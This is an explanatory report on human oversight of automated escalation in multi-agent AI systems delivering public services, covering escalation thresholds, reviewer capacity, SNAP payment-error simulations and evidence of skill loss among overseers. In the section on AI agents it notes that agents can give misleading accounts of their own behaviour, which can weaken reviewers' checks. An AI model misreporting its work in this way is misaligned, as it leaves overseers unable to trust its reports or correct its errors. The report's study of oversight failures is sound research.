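# Human oversight of automated escalation in multi-agent systems delivering public services

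## How threshold escalation works in a public service

Threshold escalation divides casework between software and staff. The software settles routine cases and hands a case to a person only when the case's score crosses a set line or the case triggers a rule. Single algorithms already sort tax returns in roughly this way. Public bodies are now planning versions in which several AI agents share the work, largely because demand is growing faster than staff numbers. Most people whose claims went through such a system would never deal with an official. Their protection would depend on the agents identifying the cases that are going wrong, and on someone then acting on them.

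An AI agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) running in a loop. It plans a step, carries it out with tools such as a database search, and uses the result to plan the next one. A *multi-agent system* is several AI agents that divide a task and pass work to one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that each agent's behaviour can then depend on the others', so the system may behave in ways that can't be predicted from any single agent's design.

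### One claim, five agents

Suppose a man whose working hours have just fallen applies for help with his rent. An intake agent reads his form and messages and records his address, household, rent, income and the date his hours fell. A document agent checks this record against his payslips, tenancy agreement and bank statements, and notes anything missing or inconsistent. An eligibility agent applies the benefit rules and calculates a weekly award. A payment agent checks his bank details and schedules the payment.

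A fifth agent coordinates the process by receiving the output of each stage and either letting the claim proceed or escalating it. *Escalation* means that an agent hands a case to a member of staff instead of settling it, and the *reviewer* is the member of staff who decides the escalated case. If nothing triggers an escalation, the system pays the claim without any official having seen it. An arrangement in which staff see only the escalated cases is called *oversight by exception*.

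Whether a case is escalated depends a lot on what the agents pass to one another. If the intake agent writes "part-time, fewer hours since May", and the eligibility agent finds no new income figure and uses the old one, the award will be wrong. But the file will look complete and consistent, so nothing in it will prompt the coordinating agent to escalate the case. This is why Reid and colleagues recommend fixed fields over free text. In their example, a claims-triage agent passes on a claim number, an incident date, an amount and a list of documents, and software can check these for gaps. They also cite a test by Barrak of a pipeline in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and another criticised the result. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. A benefits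 pipeline is different, but its later agents would also build on what the earlier ones wrote.

Designers also have to choose how many agents must flag a case before a person sees it. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a research prototype with three agents in a fixed chain. Each labels the input safe, unsafe or escalate. A label of safe or unsafe ends the process, so a clinician sees the case only if all three agents escalate it. If each agent independently escalated 90% of the cases that need a person, only 73% would reach one. The opposite design, in which any agent's flag is enough, misses fewer of these cases but creates more review work. If four agents each independently flagged 2% of the cases that don't need review, together they would flag nearly 8% of them.

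### What sets off an escalation

A *threshold* is the score above which, or the rule by which, the agents escalate a case to staff. Lowering the threshold sends staff more cases. Systems differ in what the score measures and in which errors fall below the threshold and are not escalated.

A risk score estimates how likely a new case is to involve fraud or error, usually from past cases. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses machine-learning models to find anomalies in tax returns, then compares those returns with other data to see whether the risk of identity theft or fraud is high, according to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*. This kind of score describes the claim and not whether the agents handled it properly, so an honest claim that an agent has misread can score very low.

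Confidence is a score for the agents' own answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive where the threshold ought to lie. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's decision is right, $c_w$ the cost of a wrong decision that takes effect, and $c_\ell$ the cost of the reviewer's labour. Settling the case costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average, while escalating it costs $c_\ell$ for certain. Escalation is the cheaper course whenever

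$$1-p > \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

If a wrong decision costs four times as much as a review, the agent should escalate every case in which its chance of error is above 25%. If wrongly cutting off someone's rent support costs fifty times as much as a review, the threshold falls to 2%.

The derivation assumes that the agent's estimate of $p$ is accurate. It also counts labour as the only cost of escalating, which assumes that a reviewer is available and gets the case right. The paper's own laboratory tests cast doubt on the first assumption. Eight language models worked through recorded human decisions on matters such as loan applications and hotel bookings, none of them from a public service. In 66% of 304 pairings of model and test condition, the model overestimated its own accuracy. The level of accuracy at which a model switched from mostly settling cases to mostly escalating them ranged from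 53% to over 100%. The upper end is an extrapolation from the fitted line, and it means that such a model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right.

The reliability of a confidence figure also depends on how the system obtains it. *LoMASA* (2026) measured the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy in a system that prepares sales quotes. The gap was 0.125 when the model stated its confidence in words and 0.016 when the software read the probabilities the model assigned to its options.

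Another trigger is disagreement. The coordinating agent puts the same question to two models and escalates when their answers differ. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), which concerns AI systems that settle bets on real-world events, uses both disagreement and confidence to decide what to send to people. Disagreement works as a trigger to the extent that the models err independently, and they mostly do not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors, and that the overlap is greater between models that are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Adding a different type of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs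 as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and purpose-built decision models score against a rubric, and found that the two types shared errors and that passing cases from one to the other gained little. Agreement between two agents that a claim is sound is therefore fairly weak evidence that it is.

A fixed rule needs no estimate. For example, an agency might require a reviewer for every refusal or for every payment above a certain sum. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and sending human reviewers any that are high-impact, irreversible, external or novel, or in which the agents have low confidence. Such rules are blunt, since they escalate a whole class of cases whether or not anything is wrong. However, they catch every case in that class, provided that an earlier agent recorded the relevant fact correctly.

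The claimant can also ask for a person. This trigger works even when every agent has made the same mistake. But the claimant has to know that software made the decision, suspect that the decision is wrong and find out how to object. Someone who was overpaid has little reason to do any of this.

### Ten thousand cases a week

A hypothetical service handles 10,000 cases a week. In 200 of them, the *problem cases*, the agents' decision would harm someone or break the rules if it stood. A *missed case* is a problem case that the agents settle without escalating. A *false alarm* is an escalated case with nothing wrong with it. *Precision* is the share of escalated cases that are problem cases. The *catch rate* is the share of problem cases found, measured separately for the agents and the reviewer.

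*Reviewer capacity* is the number of cases a reviewer can examine properly in a given time. At 15 minutes a case and 30 hours of reviewing a week, that comes to 120 cases. The service can set its threshold low or high:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Problem cases escalated | 180 | 120 |
| False alarms | 980 | 98 |
| All escalated cases | 1,160 | 218 |
| Precision | 15.5% | 55% |
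| Agents' catch rate | 90% | 60% |
| Missed cases | 20 | 80 |
| Review hours a week | 290 | 54.5 |
| Reviewers needed | 9.7 | 1.8 |

At the low threshold, more than four in five of the cases that staff open are false alarms. The agents wrongly flag only 10% of sound cases, but sound cases outnumber problem cases by 49 to 1. Lowering the threshold from high to low adds 942 cases to the week's queue, of which 60, or about one in sixteen, are problem cases. Staff therefore do nearly four hours of extra review for each additional problem case. An agency that puts a heavy weight on harm to claimants may well think this worthwhile, but an agency with two reviewers does not have enough staff time to do it.

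The choice of threshold also changes how staff are likely to lose attention. At the low threshold, a reviewer opens 120 cases a week and about 101 of them have nothing wrong. This can lead to *alert fatigue*, where people respond less to alerts after seeing many, especially false ones. *Automation complacency*, where people check an automated system less because it usually works, can develop even with few alerts. At the high threshold, the agents settle 9,782 cases a week, more than 99% of them correctly, and staff have little reason to look at any of these.

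Reid and colleagues discuss closely related problems together as "oversight saturation", where repeated approval requests reduce scrutiny to a reflex and over-trust stops reviewers from keeping an independent understanding of the task. Fatigue and complacency should still be distinguished, because the obvious remedy for fatigue, a higher threshold, can worsen complacency. It spares reviewers many false alarms but leaves more of the caseload to a system that nobody has reason to check.

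*Automation bias* is a narrower term that means accepting an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. For example, a reviewer might approve the rent award above while the payslip that contradicts it is open on the screen.

### Where a problem case gets lost

There are four points at which a problem case can fail to get effective human attention:

1. The agents do not escalate it. In the example this happens to 20 problem cases a week at the low threshold and to 80 at the high one.
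2. No reviewer opens it in time. A service that chose the low threshold but employed five reviewers could open 600 of its 1,160 escalated cases in a week. The other 560 would wait, and the next week's would arrive on top of them.
3. A reviewer opens it and waves it through, whether from fatigue, from trust in the agents or because the file does not show what is wrong.
4. The person who sees it has no authority to act. A clerk who can add a note to a claim but cannot stop the payment is in this position.

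Losses compound at each stage of escalation and review. Suppose the agents escalate 90% of problem cases, reviewers open 90% of those in time and recognise the problem in 80% of the cases they open, and they have the power to put things right in 95% of the cases they recognise. Although each of these rates is fairly good, the service corrects only about 123 of its 200 problem cases. The agents' catch rate also limits how many cases reviewers can correct. At the high threshold, even perfect reviewers could correct at most 120, and the rest would be corrected only through appeals or by chance.

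Some of this is easy to measure. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to track figures including the age of the queue, the time a reviewer spends on each case, the share of decisions that reviewers override, and the share of seeded errors that they catch. *Seeded errors* are known errors in cases put into the queue to test reviewers. The age of the queue helps staff detect late reviews, and the other measures help them detect whether reviewers are waving cases through. Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow or roll back an action. However, none of the measures counts missed cases, and staff in a real service, unlike the invented one, do not know how many problem cases there were at the start. To estimate that number, they would have to examine a sample of the cases that the agents settled.

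### What public bodies were running in late 2026

As of November 2026, there seems to be no public account of a government service that runs the whole arrangement, with several agents settling individual claims and staff seeing only the exceptions. No public body appears to publish the thresholds or escalation rates of such a system either. Private firms may not be much more advanced. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups, and reported that in mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents. Where a process did use several agents, they typically passed the case from one to the next, often with only one active at a time.

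*Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) applies the term "agentic AI" to systems of multiple co-ordinated agents that pursue complex objectives with minimal human supervision. Officials often apply it to systems that do much less, which makes announcements hard to interpret.

The tools that officials describe as being in live use mostly help staff or analyse documents. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that in June 2026 the chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration called agentic AI ready for mission use, but his working example was a chatbot that employees use to search the agency's own policies. He also insisted that agencies sample the output of such systems in production. PYMNTS, another trade publication, describes two uses of agentic AI, neither of which involves settling an individual's claim. One scans regulatory documents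 for the state of Virginia, and the other analyses city data for Boston's chief information officer.

Claims processing at the US Department of Veterans Affairs is a closer example. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports a congresswoman's statement that some of the department's employees had found claims-processing technologies producing incorrect information. The complaint is second-hand and gives no error rate. Amy Gleason, a senior official at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, told an audience in November that staff there and at the Department of Health and Human Services lacked agent capabilities, according to MeriTalk. She also wanted contracts to measure whether a service escalates to a human when it should, which would begin to provide the missing figures.

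An IRS pilot includes about half of the arrangement. The agency's existing models flag suspicious returns. The new agent would then read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build a case and pass it to an employee for a decision. The official who described the pilot to FedScoop said that judgments would always remain with a human, and he had no date for deployment. A person would therefore decide every case the agent prepared, but the models' threshold would still determine which returns became cases.

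Other projects are still plans. LOTI's *Agentic AI in Council Services* sets out a design by London boroughs for a shared "pre-case handling layer". It would guide residents through intake, ask for missing evidence, flag risks and prepare a structured pack for the councils' existing case systems, in areas including council tax and safeguarding referrals. The project has indicative delivery timelines but no running service. *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, a January 2026 release from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, promised an optional AI assistant to advise jobseekers on careers and finding work, with a pilot later that year. PYMNTS also states that more than half of US federal agencies are planning agentic pilots while fewer than a third have oversight frameworks, but its summary does not name the survey behind those numbers.

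An example of agents handling benefits at scale has to come from a private company. Willis Towers Watson, which administers employee benefits, runs agents across 160 vendors and more than 20 clients, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Run WTW’s Benefits Machine. Humans Still Sign Off*. The agents pass employees' choices to the vendors that set up the coverage, and they catch handoffs that go wrong. Human analysts make the final decision on eligibility, which an agent makes in the rent claim above.

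## The case for sending staff only the exceptions

People who favour oversight by exception start from the size of the caseload. In the invented service above, ten reviewers have 300 hours a week between them. They can give each case less than two minutes if they read all 10,000, but about a quarter of an hour if they read only the 1,160 that the agents escalate at the low threshold. Those 1,160 cases include 180 of the 200 problem cases, whereas a random sample of the same size would include about 23 on average.

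On this view, reviewers who give every case equal attention can give each one only a little. Suppose the agents escalate 180 of the 200 problem cases that arise each week, and reviewers recognise 80% of the problem cases they examine properly. Reviewers would then catch 144. To match this by skimming the whole caseload, they would have to recognise 72% of problem cases while spending under two minutes on each case. But the comparison depends heavily on how many problem cases the agents escalate. If the agents escalated only 40%, reviewers would catch 64, and they could match that by skimming if they recognised just 32% of problem cases.

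### Staff time and claimants' time

Much of the practical argument comes from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. State agencies decide who qualifies and how much they receive. U.S. Digital Response's *SNAP Payment Accuracy Playbook* (2026) describes one state worker with more than 2,000 assigned tasks. In *Is This Working?*, Zielinskie, Esty and colleagues argue that states can thoroughly review only a fraction of cases, and that they shouldn't thoroughly review every case even if they had enough staff, because it would slow everything down. They want reviewers to fix as many errors as possible per hour, usually by checking a few fields in many files instead of auditing whole files. So the exceptions sent to staff might be parts of cases as well as whole cases.

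Delay harms claimants too. In FedScoop's *AI can help government work better*, Paul Decker, who runs the research firm Mathematica, imagines a tool that would flag only the cases needing human judgment so that parents don't wait weeks for a benefits decision. Waiting can also make the decision worse, because agencies with backlogs are more likely to issue benefits based on outdated information, according to the anti-hunger organisation FRAC (2026). In APHSA's mid-2026 survey, *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy*, 15 of 38 state agencies said that, to reduce errors, they had focused less on paying benefits on time.

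Supporters can also argue that without a machine check, there would usually be no second check. David Knezek, chief operating officer of Michigan's health department, told state senators in March 2026 that staff could manually review relatively few SNAP cases, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The department had started using an AI tool to check cases before payment, with staff still responsible for every decision. Knezek said the tool had checked 17,500 cases in three months and found more than $150,000 of potential errors in about 1,500 of them, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). That is about $100 per flagged case, but someone still has to confirm that the errors are real. The American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch has asked for evidence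 that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English.

### The Department of Transportation debate

Ankur Saini, chief product and technology officer for several units of the US Department of Transportation, made the argument more bluntly in May 2026. He wanted AI agents to take over low-risk tasks, such as requesting documents from carriers, and saw no option but to take people out of the loop for these uses. "Otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor," he said in FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. One of his units, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, handles about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with around 7 million drivers, and it expects that many fraudulent carriers go undetected.

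Other officials in the same report disagreed. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said her side of the department would never remove humans from the process. Tiffany Swygert of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services said her agency would never replace people because its work was too complex. Officials from the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement had also voiced hesitation about AI agents.

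The two sides are closer than these statements suggest. Saini also said that government has to be able to explain its decisions, and that an agency could hand over "benign decisions" without handing over all its work. Bell and Swygert were rejecting something broader. Neither side settled how an agency would know that a decision is benign. Even a request for documents can do harm, because a SNAP household that doesn't supply them can lose its benefits for that reason alone. If the agents themselves judge which cases are benign, the safety of Saini's proposal depends on the threshold they use.

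Software suppliers make the capacity argument too. Dave Erickson of Elastic, which sells tools for monitoring such systems, told MeriTalk that agencies won't have enough people to watch every agent in a high-volume operation. He thought some decisions that follow fixed rules might not need a human.

### A simulation of checks before payment

The most detailed attempt to quantify the efficiency argument is a simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026). It compared ways of choosing what staff should double-check after a caseworker calculates a household's benefit and before the state pays it.

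States have a strong financial reason to care about payment errors. A state's payment error rate is its overpayments plus its underpayments, as a share of the SNAP benefits it issues. Under a 2025 federal law, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay at least 5% of the cost of benefits from October 2027. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, as Blake reported in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

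The simulation uses the federal quality-control data behind these rates. Every month, each state draws a random sample of households on SNAP. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and gather new information, then record any errors and their causes. Chohlas-Wood used the public records for 48 states and the District of Columbia. He trained a statistical model on data from 2022 and 2023 and tested the three strategies on data from 2024, counting a payment as wrong if it was off by more than $56.

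Under the first strategy, *risk scores*, the model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, using facts such as household size, income and housing costs. Reviewers start at the top and check a fixed set of categories, such as earned income, in each case. The score does not indicate where the error might be.

With *AI flags*, a language model reads every file, compares the documents with what the caseworker entered, and checks the calculation against state policy. When it finds a discrepancy, it shows the reviewer where to look.

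In the *combined* strategy, reviewers check all the flagged cases, starting with the riskiest, and then use any remaining time for ordinary category checks on unflagged cases.

Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect, and that 80% of its flags are real. This report calls the second figure precision, although he counts individual errors and not whole cases. He also assumed that a reviewer takes 5 minutes to check a flag and corrects a real error 80% of the time. An ordinary check takes 10 minutes per category and has a 50% chance of correcting whatever errors are there.

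Under these assumptions, 27 jurisdictions started at or above 6%. The combined strategy brought 26 of them below 6%, risk scores alone brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. The combined strategy and risk scores alone both succeeded in 25 jurisdictions. The combined strategy was cheaper in 22 of those, and in the median one, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as the combined strategy.

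California and Massachusetts show why the two methods complement each other. In California, reviewing the flags quickly brought the error rate below 6%, while using risk scores took about ten times as much staff time to do the same. In Massachusetts, the error rate was still above 6% after reviewers had worked through all the flags, because too many errors were of kinds the AI couldn't detect, so ordinary checks had to find the rest.

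### Where the factor of seven comes from

Much of the advantage comes from the assumptions. In an hour, a reviewer can check 12 flags, of which 9.6 are real on average, and correct about 7.7 errors. In the same hour, the reviewer could do six ordinary category checks and would correct three errors if every category contained one. Flags would therefore lead to about 2.6 times as many corrections even if risk scores always sent reviewers to a category with an error, and in practice many of the categories they check will contain none. Chohlas-Wood ran a similar test in which the scores revealed exactly which cases contained an error, though not where. Risk scores alone still cost three times as much as the combination.

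The assumptions about how long ordinary checks take look pessimistic. Chohlas-Wood's simulation allows 20 minutes to check earned and unearned income, but he cites a case study of one state in which experienced caseworkers checked both in under 5. He also tested 5 minutes per category, which cut the factor of seven to 3.5, but that still allows 10 minutes for work the caseworkers did in under 5. If the cost of risk-based review kept falling in proportion to the time per check, halving that time again would bring the factor to about 1.8.

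The 50% success rate may also be low. Better Government Lab's *QC Data Workshop* (2026) records a meeting of analysts from 15 states, several of whom said that second reviewers almost always catch errors. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of ordinary checks to 80%, risk scores alone cost 2.8 times as much as the combination, and at 90%, 2.5 times as much. But people at the workshop also doubted that a 5-minute review can find and fix errors, so perhaps reviewers can't be both that fast and that thorough. Chohlas-Wood changed one assumption at a time, so there is no result for checks that are both faster and better.

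Sending staff only the exceptions still seems likely to save time if the flags are as good as he assumes, because checking a specific discrepancy is quicker than searching for one. But a twofold or threefold saving is easier to defend than a sevenfold one.

### What happens if the flags or the reviewers do worse

Chohlas-Wood assumed how well the flagging tool would perform and did not run a language model on any case files. He took the errors that auditors had recorded, decided which kinds an AI could detect, dropped a fifth of those at random and added false flags. He says it remains an open question whether AI can identify SNAP errors reliably enough.

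Even the best tool will miss some errors. If a claimant never mentions a second job, the file contains nothing to flag. Chohlas-Wood therefore treated unreported income as undetectable. He counted a mixed category of incomplete or incorrect information as detectable, although some of these errors may leave no visible trace.

The table gives the number of jurisdictions, out of 27, that get below 6% when these assumptions change.

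| Assumption | AI flags alone | Flags and risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 26 |
| AI can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 |
| AI can also detect unreported information | 27 | 27 |
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags all detectable errors | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of real flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct all real flagged errors | 21 | 27 |

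The combined strategy does worst when reviewers correct fewer of the errors they are shown, because a flagged case gets no wider search. If the AI misses an error and the case has no other flag, an ordinary check may still find it. But if the AI flags the error and the reviewer wrongly dismisses the flag, nobody looks at the case again, which can leave the claimant worse off than if there had been no flag.

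Chohlas-Wood also tried a version in which reviewers follow the risk ranking throughout and can search the unflagged parts of flagged cases. This version brought all 27 jurisdictions below 6%, including the District of Columbia, which had narrowly missed that threshold under the main version, but it cost more in most of the others.

He never varied the share of flags that are real, which is probably the most important omission. If that share fell from 80% to 40%, reviewers would have to check twice as many flags to find the same number of real errors. This would take as much staff time as doubling the minutes per flag, which he did test and which cut the factor of seven to 4.2. False flags would do further damage because a falsely flagged case loses its chance of an ordinary search. The simulation also leaves out fatigue, since its reviewers stay equally accurate however many false flags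 they have seen.

### How real tools have performed

No state appears to have published the accuracy of an AI flagging tool for SNAP. Times Observer's *State unveils system to reduce SNAP error rates* (2025) reports that Pennsylvania's new case checker flagged more than 1,000 cases for extra review in a two-month pilot, but gives no figure for how many contained errors. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes states as spending millions of dollars on untested systems.

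The evidence on older, simpler tools is better. Thorn, Baier and colleagues (2025) studied the fixed rules that three states use to pick cases for review, which concern matters such as income and household size. In *Understanding Risk Assessment in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Payment Accuracy*, a study for the US Department of Agriculture, they applied these rules to audited cases from an earlier year. The last two rows below follow from the study's counts.

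| | Kansas | Missouri | Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with errors that the rules flagged | 16% | 32% | 86% |
| Share of sound cases that the rules flagged | 5% | 9% | 94% |
| Precision | 23% | 68% | 46% |
| Precision if staff picked cases at random | 8% | 38% | 48% |

None of the three states' rules comes close to catching 80% of errors with 80% precision. The Kansas and Missouri rules did much better than random selection but missed most of the cases with errors. Rhode Island's rules flagged nearly everything and, on these data, did slightly worse than random selection. The comparison is a little unfair to the rules, since the study counted errors of any size and the public data lacked one of Rhode Island's criteria. A tool that reads the documents could also do much better than one that uses only household characteristics. But it would have to do far better than these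 rules to justify the simulation's assumptions.

In actual use between April 2022 and December 2024, Wisconsin's tool flagged 18,109 cases, and staff found and fixed at least one error in 25% of them before payment. Some errors were trivial, such as a typo in an address. The state estimates that the tool prevented about $400,000 in overpayments and corrected about $300,000 in underpayments. Together, that is about $39 per flagged case, which would pay for nearly an hour of review at the $40 an hour that Chohlas-Wood assumes. Targeted review may therefore be worth its cost even when staff find no errors in three-quarters of the flagged cases.

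There is little evidence that such tools reduce a state's overall error rate. Thorn and colleagues could test this only for Minnesota. After the state adopted a tool, its error rate fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to six other jurisdictions. A second test found no sustained run of low quarterly rates. The researchers treat both results as exploratory.

### Savings for the state and protection for the claimant

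The 6% target measures only part of what matters to the public. It counts underpayments, so a state gains by correcting them. But *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026), an analysis of the same federal data, notes that states currently face no penalty for wrongly denying or ending an eligible household's benefits. A review system could therefore reach the target while refusing people who qualify. The public data also exclude households that auditors found wholly ineligible, although analysts at the Better Government Lab workshop ranked eligibility mistakes as the second-largest source of error. Partly for this reason, the simulation's error rates start below the official ones, which makes 6% easier to reach.

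SNAP review also differs from the multi-agent systems that public bodies are planning. In the simulation, a caseworker has already decided every case, and the flags only direct a second check. Full oversight by exception would remove that first human decision. The simulation supports using AI to direct extra scrutiny, but it provides much less support for using AI to remove the scrutiny that cases already get.

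### What a field trial would have to measure

A trial would first have to measure how many flags are correct and how many errors the tool misses. Chohlas-Wood suggests comparing its flags with independent human assessments of the same cases. The assessors would also need to review a random sample of unflagged cases and interview those households again, because an undisclosed job won't appear in the file.

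The next step would be to measure how many minutes reviewers spend on each flag in their normal work, and what share of real errors they correct and what share they wrongly dismiss. Zielinskie and colleagues suggest a simple randomised design in which a team selects even-numbered cases in the old way and odd-numbered cases in the new way, then compares the errors found. They think a week or two might be enough. That could show which method finds more errors, but it would take months to show whether reviewers stay as careful after hundreds of false flags. The trial should also compare the errors left in each group after review.

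Finally, the trial would have to track what happens to claimants. Chohlas-Wood wants evaluators to measure how long people wait, how many extra documents they must supply and whether they get the correct amount. Zielinskie and colleagues would also track denials for missed interviews and missing papers. States already audit a sample of the cases they deny or close, so a trial could use the same kind of audit to compare wrongful denials under the two methods.

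## The case that overseeing exceptions weakens the overseer

In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged to them, however long the flagging tool has been in use. The main psychological objection to oversight by exception is that this figure would probably fall over time. On this view, people learn to recognise a bad case by deciding many ordinary ones, so an agency that automates the ordinary cases gradually loses the skill it expects of its reviewers.

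### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft, where machines were taking over the controls from people. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can. Operators are left with the tasks that designers couldn't automate, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that come from doing the job. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they build it up only by acting and seeing the results. An operator who spends months watching a plant run itself therefore gets worse at running it. But he has to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than usual.

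The operator also has to take over without knowing much about what the plant has been doing. Someone who runs a plant by hand keeps track of its current state and what it is likely to do next. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time. Researchers now call this kind of knowledge *situation awareness*, which means perceiving and understanding what matters in a system's current state.

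Checking the computer's decisions is hard for a different reason. If a designer installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, it is unclear how the operator could tell when it has decided badly. Bainbridge thinks the operator can judge only whether the computer's decisions look acceptable overall.

The problem should get worse over time. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, but their successors will never have done so. A pilot scheme staffed by experienced caseworkers could therefore make oversight by exception look safer than it would be ten years later. Better automation also gives supervisors less practice. Bainbridge therefore suggests that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, which an agency that automates to save staff time may not have budgeted for.

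### A benefits officer who no longer decides ordinary claims

Suppose an officer previously decided rent claims like the one above, from a man whose working hours had just fallen. She saw many payslips from people in his position and knew roughly how soon a cut in hours lowers their pay. A claim with fewer hours and the same income would have looked odd to her, even though every document was in order.

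Then the agents take over the ordinary claims. Two years later, they escalate a similar claim because the address on the tenancy agreement doesn't match the form. She corrects the address and approves the award, which still uses the old income figure. The agents directed her to the wrong part of the file, and she no longer has the practice that would have made her look at the rest.

Her sense of what is normal may shift as well. In the invented service with 10,000 cases a week, problem cases make up 2% of all cases, but 15.5% of those that reach reviewers at the low threshold and 55% at the high one. Even the sound cases in her queue are unusual, because something about each one triggered an escalation. She might become too suspicious of claimants, or so used to oddities that they stop bothering her.

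The low threshold should preserve more of the reviewer's skill. Bainbridge observes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their normal work. Ten reviewers sharing the queue at the low threshold would each open about 98 sound cases a week, compared with about 49 for each of two reviewers at the high threshold. So the false alarms that cause fatigue also provide some practice, though with an odd selection of cases.

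Bainbridge's point about situation awareness applies less well to benefits, because a rent claim mostly stays the same while the officer reads the file, whereas a plant keeps changing while the operator thinks. Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. But people lose knowledge they don't use, whatever the pace of the work, and there is no obvious reason why benefits officers would be an exception.

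### The extension to AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents make these problems worse. An older system might give its overseer a single risk score to check, while an agent produces a long record of its reasoning, plans, tool use and messages to other agents. This record is spread across different components, and parts of it change or disappear. Facts can also get lost between agents, as the income figure did in the rent claim.

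To catch that mistake, the officer would have to notice that the eligibility agent never requested a new figure. That would mean comparing what each agent received with what it passed on, perhaps within 15 minutes. A summary from the coordinating agent would save time, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. So casework may involve a loss of situation awareness after all, because although the claim does not change, the officer was absent while the agents worked on it and has to reconstruct what they did.

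*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also says that people need situation awareness to take over safely when an AI system reaches the limits of its competence. It adds that real-time oversight of multi-agent systems may be infeasible, but it cites earlier work by Passi for that claim, so the claim does not independently support Passi's paper with Mitchell and Ghosh.

Mitchell and colleagues' most distinctive claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, and people who rely on AI get less practice at weighing evidence themselves. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train the system using approvals as a sign of success, a tired reviewer's approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries make it easier for the next reviewer to approve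 without thinking.

This is a position paper, and its evidence covers only part of the argument. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on automation bias and complaints from people who supervise coding agents. They also cite a study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. This is fairly good evidence that people take shortcuts when they supervise agents.

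The claim that supervising agents makes people steadily worse at it is an inference from this research and from older work on automation. Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that followed overseers of agents for months and measured their decline, and they call for more research on the question. They also present the feedback loop as a possibility. It would arise only if developers trained on reviewers' approvals without checking them against something else.

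They also focus mainly on people who use an agent for their own work and approve its steps as it goes. A benefits reviewer, by contrast, receives a case after agents have worked on it. She may get fewer approval requests than a developer who watches an agent write code, but she also has less contact with the work.

### Detection rates before and after AI in Polish clinics

The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The software switched on or off automatically depending on the day, so the researchers could compare how well doctors did without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

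The researchers looked at 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

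The AI did not clearly make up for the loss. When it was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is better than 22.4% but no better than their rate before the clinics had AI. The difference from that earlier rate was not statistically significant.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the doctors may have been more rushed or tired, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to a pause in Poland's screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They also note that the clinics with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which would happen if some of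 those rates had been high by chance.

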